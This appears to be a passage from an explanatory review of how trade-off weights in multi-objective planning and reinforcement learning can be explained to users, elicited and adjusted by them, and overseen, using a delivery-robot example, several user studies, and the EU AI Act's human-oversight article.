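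None of these groups was shown the weights, which would have been easy to misread. The car's formula has −64 for closeness to the other car, −1 for changing speed, −0.5 for distance from its goal, and −0.1 each for acceleration and turning. Huang and colleagues describe this car as not overly cautious about keeping away from others, although the weights alone suggest extreme caution. The −64 isn't directly comparable with the other weights because they rescaled the other four features to run from 0 to 1, but not closeness.

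### Stating the reward directly

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah at MIT have compared the two approaches. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) gives teaching as one motive, since someone who can see what a robot has misunderstood about her wishes can correct it faster. The paper outlines a plan to compare six kinds of explanation, three that describe a reward's features and three that show behaviour.

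*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports that stating the reward directly was effective regardless of how many features it had. But complete or nearly complete information was associated with a higher mental workload, and rewards with more features were harder to understand and more tiring. The next best approach was *abstraction*, Sanneman and Shah's term for grouping related features and explaining the groups. With complex rewards, abstraction was also associated with a lower workload and better ratings.

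*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) extends the experiments to people who have to do several tasks at once and to teams of several agents. The same conflict between complete information and workload appeared. Groupings helped, but only if they suited the task and the user. People gave better ratings when there were more agents, perhaps because each agent's plan was simpler.

As objectives are added, the number of examples needed grows faster than the number of weights. A designer can describe a weighted sum of *n* objectives with *n* − 1 exchange rates, so three objectives need two rates and ten need nine. Showing viewers each objective both winning and losing against every other takes *n*(*n* − 1) examples, or 6 for three objectives and 90 for ten. One trip can illustrate several conflicts, so the real number may be lower, but people are unlikely to watch dozens of recordings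 to learn about a delivery robot. For three objectives, the robot's owner could state the two rates and add a few examples on either side of a threshold. For ten, she would have to group the objectives.

### How much detail to give

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) measures how much accuracy is lost by grouping. Suppose a corridor has four rooms, two with a penalty of 2 for entering and two with no penalty. An explanation that groups the rooms by penalty is exact. If it groups them by side of the corridor, and each side has one room of each kind, the best guess for every room is 1 and the average squared error is also 1. Both explanations are equally detailed because they have two groups, but only the first helps the reader tell which rooms have a penalty.

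Sanneman and colleagues call this error *distortion*. They measure detail, or *complexity*, in bits, and each doubling of the number of equal-sized groups adds one bit. A program finds good groupings by maximising

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) − *β* *I*(*X*; *Z*)

*X* is the full set of features, *Y* is the reward and *Z* is the group. The first term measures how much information the groups give about the reward, the second measures how detailed the groups are, and *β* sets the penalty for detail.

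In one experiment, 51 people saw heat maps of a five-by-five grid in which each square had a reward between −1 and 1. The rewards either fell off smoothly from a single best square or were random. The maps divided the grid into one to eight regions. To vary accuracy separately from detail, Sanneman and colleagues included deliberately unhelpful maps that grouped squares by row or column. A second experiment, with 47 people, used colours instead of squares. After exclusions, 45 people remained in each experiment, or about three for every map.

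Participants took two tests. In one, they ranked features by importance, and the score was the number of pairs that their ranking shared with the true one, divided by the number of pairs in either. In the other, they drew the best path they could, which scored

1 − (best reward − participant's reward) / (best reward − worst reward)

They also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on mental effort. The table shows the rank correlations.

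| Reward | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Detail and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Smooth colours | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Uneven colours | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

Inaccurate maps consistently made the rankings worse. In the colour experiment, accuracy had no clear effect on the paths, perhaps because the pictures were more complicated. The evidence that detail is tiring is weaker. Only the random grid showed a significant effect on its own, but when both grids were analysed together, each extra bit added 33.5 points to a workload score that started at about 80.

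The two tests measure different things. In the same combined analysis, people with a perfectly accurate map could be expected to score about 1, the maximum, on paths but only 0.35 on rankings. The ranking score is strict, since someone who gets three-quarters of the pairs right scores only 0.6. Still, a person may predict an agent's behaviour well without being able to rank what it values. Sanneman's thesis reports a similar difference between sharing an agent's features and weights and sharing its policy.

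The ranking test also suits these grids better than it would suit a robot. All the squares use the same unit, so a larger weight means that a square matters more. A study that asked people to rank time, collisions and privacy by weight would count a common mistake as correct, because people already tend to judge importance without regard to range.

### Which explanations people prefer

Some researchers, such as Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, ask people which explanation they like best. Their study was about *belief-desire-intention* agents, whose programs include the agent's beliefs and goals. People also explain their own actions by beliefs and desires, as well as by *valuings*, which express a liking or dislike for an action or its result.

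In the study's scenario, a phone assistant called SAM buys its owner a bus ticket home, although she usually walks or cycles. Participants ranked five explanations made up of different reasons, which were beliefs, desires, valuings or links. A belief might be that no bicycle was available, and a desire that SAM wanted her to be able to catch the bus. The valuing was that the bus was quicker than walking and that SAM believed speed mattered most to her. The link was that she needed a ticket to travel.

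| Kind of reason | Effect on the odds that people preferred an explanation |
|---|---|
| Valuing | 11 times as high |
| Belief | 2.3 times as high |
| Desire | 1.7 times as high |
| Link | 69% lower |

The favourite explanation combined beliefs with a valuing. Links appeared only in the longest explanation, so people may have disliked its length instead.

Valuings are the closest of these reasons to an agent's weights, and their popularity suggests that people want to hear about priorities. But this one leaves out how many minutes SAM treats as worth the fare, so the owner couldn't predict what it would do if the fare doubled. It also includes a claim about her own priorities that she has some reason to doubt, given her habit of walking. Winikoff and Sidorenko asked whether the explanations were believable, acceptable and comprehensible, but did not test whether anyone could predict SAM's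 next choice.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shortens such explanations by leaving out reasons that don't bear on a named alternative. If an agent fetches coffee from a kitchen that requires a staff card, the full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. The answer to "why your own card rather than a colleague's?" has two: the agent's own card was available, and the agent prefers using it. The second reason is a valuing, but it only restates the choice, much as "not worth it" does in the delivery robot's explanations.

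Winikoff compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation for two imaginary systems, a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios each. He analysed 104 of 161 responses after removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where people preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one explained why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake but left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which may be what people wanted to know.

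Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones in both systems, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people given none.

All of these responses are opinions, including those on understanding, because people rated their own. Tests of performance can give different results. Winikoff cites a driving study in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding but made people better at assigning responsibility for a collision or near miss. Reward bars helped people describe a game-playing agent but not predict what it would do. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several kinds of explanation for people working with an agent, and found benefits from counterfactual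 explanations and shortcomings in confidence scores. A confidence score shows how sure the agent is, but not what it gave up.

### Checking the words against the agent

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) uses fixed sentence templates to answer questions about teams of robots. The program records simulated runs and works out which tasks came before which. It then finds the shortest logical condition that separates the moments when the robots complete a task from all other moments, and puts that condition into a template. The answer might be that task A must come before task C and that task B "may" have to, where "may" means that the recordings don't settle the order.

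Boggess and colleagues prove that their summary of a run matches what each robot did. In two user studies, their summaries and explanations improved both people's ratings and their understanding, as measured by questions about the robots. However, the system answers questions about task order and cooperation, not about the trade-offs the robots make.

A language model can write more natural sentences than a template, but Montese (2026) warns in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that its output is less certain to reflect the causes of a decision, because it learns to predict the next word. She does not test this and leaves it as a question for future research.

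Suppose a language model explained the delivery robot's choice on the two-route map with "I took the longer route because it was safer." The longer route actually has twice the collision cost, but many people would believe the explanation. A program could catch the error by comparing the sentence with the two value vectors. "I always keep out of people's rooms" is harder to check because it is true of this trip. To discover that it is false, the designer has to run the planner on other maps, such as the earlier variant in which location 2 is public. A user study that only asks people to rate the explanations would miss both errors.

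Descriptions of priorities can also be wrong when no language model is involved. Montese wants to explain how agents rank several aims, and estimates a car's aims from recordings of its driving. Her earlier method measures an intention by the probability that the car will do something, such as stop for a pedestrian. A low probability could mean that the car gives the aim little weight or that it has little chance of achieving it. She therefore also calculates the highest probability the car could reach if it chose every action for that aim. If the car could easily stop but rarely does, the low probability reflects its priorities.

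### Accepting wrong choices

*Over-reliance* means accepting a system's choice when it is wrong. To measure it, a study has to include wrong choices and report separately how often people accept right and wrong ones. If an explanation raised acceptance of both from 60% to 80%, it would do well in a survey on trust, but people would be no better at telling right choices from wrong ones.

Winikoff describes his two systems as trustworthy, so he could count higher trust as a good result, but his study can't show whether the same explanations would have raised trust in a bad decision. Sukkerd and colleagues included unsuitable plans, and people accepted far fewer of them when explanations compared the robot's plan with alternatives.

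An explanation can also make people too sceptical. Winikoff cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations. If the recommendations were sound, the explanations left those people worse off. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations lower trust whether or not the system deserves it, and recommends letting users name the alternative they have in mind.

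Huang and colleagues took over-reliance into account in another way, by penalising confident wrong answers more than hesitant ones in their scoring. Their participants relied too heavily on the examples when they took one manoeuvre for a fixed rule. To try to prevent this, the researchers also showed the opposite manoeuvre. The delivery robot's owner could likewise show one trip on which the robot avoids a room and another on which it doesn't.

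The risk is particularly high after an agent changes in response to a user's feedback. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that such updates can make an agent worse, because rewards are hard to design, and that a few recordings don't show how the new policy behaves elsewhere. Users may then assume that the agent has improved. They need an explanation of how the new policy differs from the old one. If an office worker complains and the robot stops crossing her room, she should also be able to see whose room it crosses now.

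## Letting people choose between plans and change the weights

If an office worker persuades the robot's owner to keep it out of her room, she has changed the trade-off, but only through the owner, who may have had to ask an engineer. Hayes and colleagues object to leaving trade-offs to engineers. They call the usual trial-and-error tuning "semi-blind" because the designer sees only the plans produced by the weights she guesses.

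The three routes from the earlier example of weight regions (9 minutes with 1 point of intrusiveness, 4 minutes with 4 points, 1 minute with 9 points) show how the designer can miss an option. Suppose she puts a weight of 0.3 on minutes, gets the 9-minute route and finds it too slow. She then tries 0.7, gets the 1-minute route and decides it is good enough. She never learns about the 4-minute route, which the robot takes only at weights between 0.375 and 0.625.

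She also can't tell in advance how far to move a weight. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 changes nothing, but doubling it again to 0.4 cuts the trip from 9 minutes to 4. Hayes and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants a power system to double its average output and can't do so just by doubling the reward for output.

As evidence, Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study used a single hand-made reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several formulas and settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than those in the first. This is only one case, and their claim that a tuned agent can end up arbitrarily far from the best one leaves open how often that happens.

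Their other complaint is about who decides. An engineer who sets the weights for a reservoir is deciding how much flood risk people on the shore should bear so that farmers downstream can irrigate. Hayes and colleagues think this decision belongs to a government or council, at least when much is at stake. They discuss several ways to organise it, which come down to three arrangements:

| Arrangement | When people state the trade-off | Main cost |
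|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed first | Before any planning | They commit themselves before they know what is possible |
| Choice from computed alternatives | After planning | Someone has to compute and compare many plans |
| Repeated adjustment | After each result | Someone may have to live with an unsuitable plan first |

Fixing the weights first still makes sense when people know their priorities and don't expect them to change, because the program then has to find only one plan. But people do change their minds, and an agent trained for one set of weights then needs retraining.

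### Choosing after seeing the alternatives

Wan, Zhang and Song (2020), in *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control*, designed a tool that lets governments choose from computed alternatives during an epidemic. Officials pick one of a few levels of restriction, and the two objectives are to limit new infections and the economic cost of the restrictions. At each decision date, the tool works in three steps:

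1. It estimates how fast the disease spreads under each level of restriction, using the case counts so far.
2. It finds a policy for each of a range of weights on economic cost.
3. It simulates each policy many times and displays the range of infections and costs that could follow.

Officials then compare these forecasts instead of naming a weight. Wan and colleagues think a weight is easy to name only when both objectives share a unit, for example when officials can express economic losses as damage to public health. The researchers demonstrated the tool on the spread of COVID-19 in China.

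The choice stays manageable because officials only have to decide what to do until the next decision date. If the tool tries twenty weights and there are three levels of restriction, many of the twenty policies must recommend the same level today. However, the forecasts depend on estimates that are weakest at the start of an outbreak, when the decisions may matter most. The tool also never shows officials unsupported compromises, which are those that no weighted sum would select.

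Computing the alternatives doesn't settle who should choose among them. *A Brief Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system expert who can inspect the computed policies before anyone makes a decision. That expert may be no better able than an engineer to speak for the farmers or the people on the shore.

### Long lists of plans

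With more objectives, the list of alternatives can become too long to read. Mischek and Musliu (2024), in *Preference Explanation and Decision Support for Multi-Objective Real-World Test Laboratory Scheduling*, worked with an industrial laboratory whose planners assign tests to dates, staff and equipment. The planners want few separate jobs, few different people on each project, short projects, work finished by the internal due dates, and staff from a preferred list. For each of 27 such scheduling problems, the researchers' program found between 2 and 1,037 alternative schedules, with an average of 349.

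One remedy is to leave out plans nobody would want. Hayes and colleagues recommend first collecting what is known about the users' preferences and then computing only the plans that could suit them. For example, if everyone in the robot's building would put a weight of at least 0.4 on minutes, the designer can drop the 9-minute route.

Another approach is to draw the plans so people can compare them at a glance. A *parallel coordinates* chart has a vertical axis for each objective and a line for each plan. The line crosses each axis at the plan's value for that objective. On a chart of the three routes, the 1-minute route's line would start at the bottom of the time axis and rise to the top of the intrusiveness axis, while the 9-minute route's line would fall from top to bottom. Lines that cross between the two axes show that the objectives conflict.

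Mischek and Musliu chose this chart because it shows every plan's actual values, whereas the statistical plots that Wohlrab and colleagues used merge objectives to fit the plans on a page. In their tool, a planner can set limits on any objective, and the program greys out the schedules that exceed them. She can also colour the lines by their value on one objective, or edit the weights and see which schedule becomes the best. Mischek and Musliu cite WeightLifter, a system from 2017, as an earlier example of a chart with tools for filtering, inspecting, ranking and selecting plans.

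Even a clear chart can hide differences in behaviour, as in the submarine example from Mone and colleagues. Two of the robot's routes might have the same values, and so the same line on the chart, but pass through different people's rooms. Mone and colleagues compare recorded runs to help someone pick one policy from the Pareto front. A useful summary of each route would include its time, its expected collisions and the names of the rooms it crosses.

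### Adjusting after each result

People may not know what they want until they have seen a plan in use. Hayes and colleagues describe a "review and adjust" scenario in which a user picks a policy from a computed set, reviews it and picks another if her priorities have changed.

The review can also reveal a missing objective. In their example, an agent controls traffic in part of a city and treats pollution as one total. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school. Changing the weight on the total can't reliably fix this, because a gram of pollution counts the same everywhere. The designer has to split the objective in two, one for the whole area and one for sensitive places such as schools.

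People who adjust the weights repeatedly can still miss options, as the engineer did. If the sender gets a slider for the weight on minutes, she may also try only 0.3 and 0.7 and miss at least one of the three routes. The program could prevent this by marking the weights at which the route changes and showing her all three routes before she chooses.

Switching plans can also be expensive and disruptive. Hayes and colleagues discuss governments that buy military equipment, where a submarine may take more than ten years to build. A new government may have different priorities, but changing the orders can mean financial penalties, retraining for personnel and a period with an unbalanced force. The plan that best fits the new priorities may therefore not be worth switching to.

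In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose that the agent make the adjustments itself. It would learn a range of policies in advance and start with a default. After each task, it would judge from the user's facial expression or wordless sounds whether the policy suited them, and switch to another if it didn't. The user wouldn't have to answer questions or understand the weights.

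Such a reaction is hard to interpret, since a sender who frowns at the robot may be annoyed by the delay, the noise or a phone call. Harland and colleagues suggest comparing the result on each objective with an ideal value and using the gaps to decide how far to change each preference. They accept that such correction always comes late, because the agent has to behave badly before anyone reacts. By then the user may have changed her own behaviour, in which case the new policy fits the previous situation. They recommend explaining each change to the user and making amends where the earlier behaviour did harm. The paper proposes a design but does not test it on people.

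### Advice on which weight to change

A planner who dislikes a schedule has to work out which weights to change. With five objectives, she can raise one weight and lower another in 20 ways, before she decides how far to move them.

R-XIMO, a method from 2022, advises people who state the values they hope to reach on each objective instead of setting weights. A sender might ask for 4 minutes, no collisions and 1 point of intrusiveness, and the program would return a Pareto-optimal plan that reflects those wishes. She then names the objective she most wants to improve, the *target*. The program estimates which of her other wishes did most to worsen the target and calls that objective the *rival*. It then advises her to ask for a better value on the target and accept a worse one on the rival.

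A Finnish forestry expert tried R-XIMO on a problem that involved timber income, stored carbon and wildlife habitat. He liked the short suggestions and thought they had saved him some rounds of adjustment. He found the full explanations too long and ignored them, and he didn't always understand why the program had picked a particular objective. In numerical tests on two other problems, following the advice improved the target about 70–80% of the time. Simply asking for more on the target worked about as often, but the improvements were smaller.

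Mischek and Musliu adapted the method to weights. They use the *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the objectives with their weights, and the result is the target's value in the chosen plan. Imagine that all the weights start at zero and the program switches them on one at a time, choosing the best plan after each step. An objective's Shapley value is the average change in the target when its weight is switched on, taken over every possible order:

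*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of objectives, and the sum covers every set *S* of objectives that excludes *i*. *v*(*S*) is the target's value in the plan that is best when only the weights on the objectives in *S* count. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the objectives in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

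Suppose the robot has a weight of 1 on each of three objectives and can take one of three routes:

| Route | Minutes | Collision points | Intrusiveness points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the offices | 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| Through the lobby | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Round by the corridor | 8 | 4 | 1 | 13 |

It takes the lobby route. The sender wants a faster delivery, so time is the target. The program finds the best route for each set of weights:

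| Weights switched on | Best route | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | All routes tie | 5 (assumed, the average) |
| Time | Offices | 2 |
| Collisions | Lobby | 5 |
| Intrusiveness | Corridor | 8 |
| Time and collisions | Offices | 2 |
| Time and intrusiveness | Corridor | 8 |
| Collisions and intrusiveness | Corridor | 8 |
| All three | Lobby | 5 |

Three objectives can be switched on in six orders. Intrusiveness lengthens the trip from 5 minutes to 8 in the two orders where it comes first and the one where it comes second after collisions. It lengthens the trip from 2 minutes to 8 in the order where it comes second after time, and from 2 to 5 in the two orders where it comes last. The Shapley value of intrusiveness is the average of these six increases, 3.5 minutes. The same calculation gives −2.5 minutes for time and −1 minute for collisions.

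Intrusiveness is therefore the competing objective, and the advice is to raise the weight on time and lower the weight on intrusiveness. If the sender multiplies the time weight by 1.5 and divides the intrusiveness weight by 1.5, the total is 11 for the office route and 11.83 for the lobby route, so the robot takes the 2-minute office route. With only one of these changes, the robot would still take the lobby route.

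The 5 minutes assumed for the case with no weights affects the Shapley values but not the choice of rival. If it were 2 minutes, all three values would rise by 1, and the value for collisions would go from −1 to 0. A program that shows users whether an objective helps or harms the target could therefore show a different result because of an arbitrary starting value.

The advice also leaves out what the change would make worse. The office route saves the sender 3 minutes but adds 4 points of intrusiveness and 1 collision point. She needs to see both routes' values before she accepts the new weights.

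With five objectives, the program has to find the best plan for 32 sets of weights. This is quick if it chooses from a list of schedules it has already computed, so Mischek and Musliu can calculate the Shapley values exactly. R-XIMO has to approximate them because it can't leave out one of the user's desired values and must replace it with typical values from the Pareto front.

### The test on 27 scheduling problems

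Mischek and Musliu tested the advice by simulation. They made each of the five objectives the target in turn and changed the weights by a factor of 1.5, 2 or 10. The initial weights were either all equal or random powers of ten between 1 and 10,000, which are similar to the weights the laboratory uses. They compared the full advice with four alternatives: raising only the target's weight, lowering only the rival's, raising the target's and lowering a random other objective's, and lowering only a random other objective's.

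The full advice did best. It improved the target in 39.4% of trials, with both halves contributing, and produced the largest average improvements.

In most of the other trials, the target stayed the same. There are several reasons for this:

- A change that stays within one schedule's weight region leaves the schedule as it was. Smaller factors therefore succeeded less often.
- A new schedule may have the same value on the target as the old one.
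- One weight may be so large that the others hardly count. If one objective has a weight of 10,000 and the target has a weight of 1, multiplying the target's weight by ten still leaves it a thousand times smaller.
- If the target already has the largest weight, raising it further has little effect, since the schedule may already be the best available on that objective.

Mischek and Musliu also report that, 81.4% of the time, the full advice led to the best result that could be reached by raising at most one weight and lowering at most one other. If this is a share of all trials, as it appears to be, then in at least 42% of trials no such change would have improved the target. A planner in that position needs to be told that such changes won't help, or she may keep trying them.

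The advice can also make the target worse. Raising the target's weight can't do this on its own, provided the program picks the best schedule from a fixed list. But lowering the rival's weight gives the remaining objectives more influence, and one of them may conflict with the target more than the rival did. The test counted a trial as a success if the target improved, however much the other objectives worsened, so the 39.4% doesn't measure how often a planner would have preferred the new schedule.

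### What two schedulers thought of the tool

Two experts from the laboratory tried the tool on a problem from its own database. Both already used programs with weighted objectives for daily scheduling. They filtered the schedules, inspected one in detail, changed the weights to improve one objective, and exported the schedules they liked.

Both experts found it helpful to see alternatives instead of a single "best" schedule. One would have liked to use the tool for all scheduling, and also valued seeing the full range of each objective, which shows what is achievable. People need to know this range to give sensible answers in swing weighting.

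The two experts gave the tool an average of 80 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, compared with a typical 68, though Mischek and Musliu note that two people are too few for a reliable figure. The lowest marks were for ease of use, and both experts had to ask what the arrows showing the Shapley values meant. An upward arrow beside an objective means that its weight is increasing the target's value. Lower values are better in this tool, so the planner should reduce that weight, but a user could easily read the arrow as advice to raise it. The researchers later added written suggestions, and the laboratory now uses the updated tool in its daily work.

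The experts also asked to work in reverse, by picking a schedule and having the program find weights that would make it the best. For a fixed list of plans, the program can do this by solving inequalities, because the chosen plan's total must be no higher than any other plan's. For the 4-minute route, any weight on minutes from 0.375 to 0.625 works. A weight near the middle is safest because a small change won't alter the route.

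The inequalities have no solution for an unsupported plan, such as the earlier compromise of 6 minutes and 6 points. The program should then report that no weights select the planner's schedule, and let her use it anyway. Even when weights can be found, they may not produce a similar schedule the following week, when the tests and staff are different.

### Learning weights from comparisons

A person who can't state her weights may still be able to say which of two plans she prefers. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) shows how a program can estimate her weights from such answers.

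The method assumes that a user values each plan by a weighted sum of its scores on the objectives, with weights the program doesn't know, and that she can't tell two plans apart if their totals are very close. The program first finds the best plan for each objective on its own and has her compare them to find a benchmark plan she values highly. It then picks other plans that differ from the benchmark in as many independent ways as possible, and uses further comparisons to estimate the ratio of each plan's value to the benchmark's. These ratios give equations for the weights.

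With two objectives, one equation is enough to find their relative weights. Suppose one plan saves the sender 8 minutes compared with doing nothing, and another prevents 4 points of intrusiveness. If she values the two plans equally, then 8*w*₁ = 4*w*₂, and a point of intrusiveness is worth 2 minutes to her. Shao and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives.

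Full policies are hard to compare, and a single trip can mislead if a policy's results vary, so they show her a few possible trips for each policy, with their probabilities. They choose the trips so that the probability-weighted average of their values equals the policy's value vector. With three objectives, four trips are always enough.

In their example, driving to the airport takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and 3 hours otherwise, while the underground always takes an hour. The drive averages 54 minutes, so a traveller who cares only about average time should drive. Many people would take the underground because they can't risk missing a flight. The program would have to attribute that choice to some other objective, such as scenery or cost, and would infer the wrong weights. Their guarantees hold only for people whose preferences follow a weighted sum of averages.

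Similar methods have worked with experts. *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI* (Mannion, Heintz and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of traffic regulation with 11 objectives, in which Zintgraf and colleagues used comparisons between pairs of outcomes to model specialists' preferences. Learned weights still need checking, because an error in the model might otherwise go unnoticed until the robot acts on it. A program could show the weights as exchange rates and let the user say whether they agree.

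### Who sets the weights

These methods all help one person find a suitable plan, but the delivery robot affects several people. The sender wants speed, the office workers want to be left alone, and the owner may care most about repair bills and complaints. If the robot learned its weights from the sender's comparisons, it would favor her preferences over the office workers'. Harland and colleagues' agent could store a separate profile for each user, but separate profiles don't help when the same trip affects two people with different wishes.

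Large surveys can include more people. Mannion and colleagues discuss the Moral Machine, a study that collected tens of millions of choices between scenarios involving self-driving cars and used them to model voters' collective preferences. They doubt that answers to such carefully designed questions carry over to real situations. The majority in a survey may also have little to lose. For example, a hundred senders would outvote three office workers on the robot's weights.

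Mannion and colleagues suggest another approach. The designer first builds a separate formula for each person or group, using their own priorities, and then combines the results with a rule that protects whoever does worst. One such rule, the *generalised Gini welfare function*, sorts the scores and gives the lowest one the largest weight. Suppose a route through the offices is worth 10 to the sender and 1 to an office worker, and a route through the lobby is worth 5 to each. With a plain sum, the office route scores higher, 11 to 10. With a weight of two-thirds on the lower score and one-third on the higher, the lobby route scores higher, 5 to 4.

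This rule requires scores that are comparable between people, and a sender could distort the result by exaggerating her need for speed. Somebody also has to choose the two-thirds figure, which is a judgement about fairness. But that judgement is separate from what each person wants, and people can debate it without knowing anything about the robot's map.

Hayes and colleagues reject a different shortcut, in which researchers treat each objective as a person and let the objectives vote or bargain. The resulting compromise may not be one that any actual person would want. The sender cares about time and privacy to different degrees, and a vote between "time" and "privacy" does not account for this.

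A simpler option for an office is to divide the decision: the owner and staff could agree on the shortest detour the robot must accept to avoid a private room, and senders could then choose any route that respects it. This works only if the staff have a real say in the agreement. In the test laboratory, the employees whose work the program schedules do not set the weights. The formula includes their qualifications and the lists of preferred staff, and an information system shows them the data and rules behind the current schedule, which a human planner can change by hand.

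### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Mannion and colleagues argue that a separate value for each objective makes an agent easier for people to oversee. Guidelines by a European Commission expert group listed human oversight as one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The EU's AI Act has since made it a legal duty for *high-risk* systems, which include some used in employment, education and critical infrastructure.

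Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its abilities and limits and interpret its output correctly. These overseers must also be able to stay alert to over-reliance, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. How much this requires depends on the risks and on how people use the system.

According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

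Article 14 does not require anyone to publish weights or let users change them. Still, an overseer who sees only a weighted total would struggle to interpret it correctly, and she can't judge when to override a plan without knowing what it sacrifices. Seeing the exchange rates between objectives and the rejected alternatives would help her do both.

Article 14 gives these powers to the overseers, not to everyone the system affects. Software that plans parcel routes inside an office is also unlikely to count as high-risk, although the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that allocate tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour or personal traits. The office worker who wants the robot to stay out of her room would therefore probably have to rely on her employer or the robot's owner rather than on Article 14.
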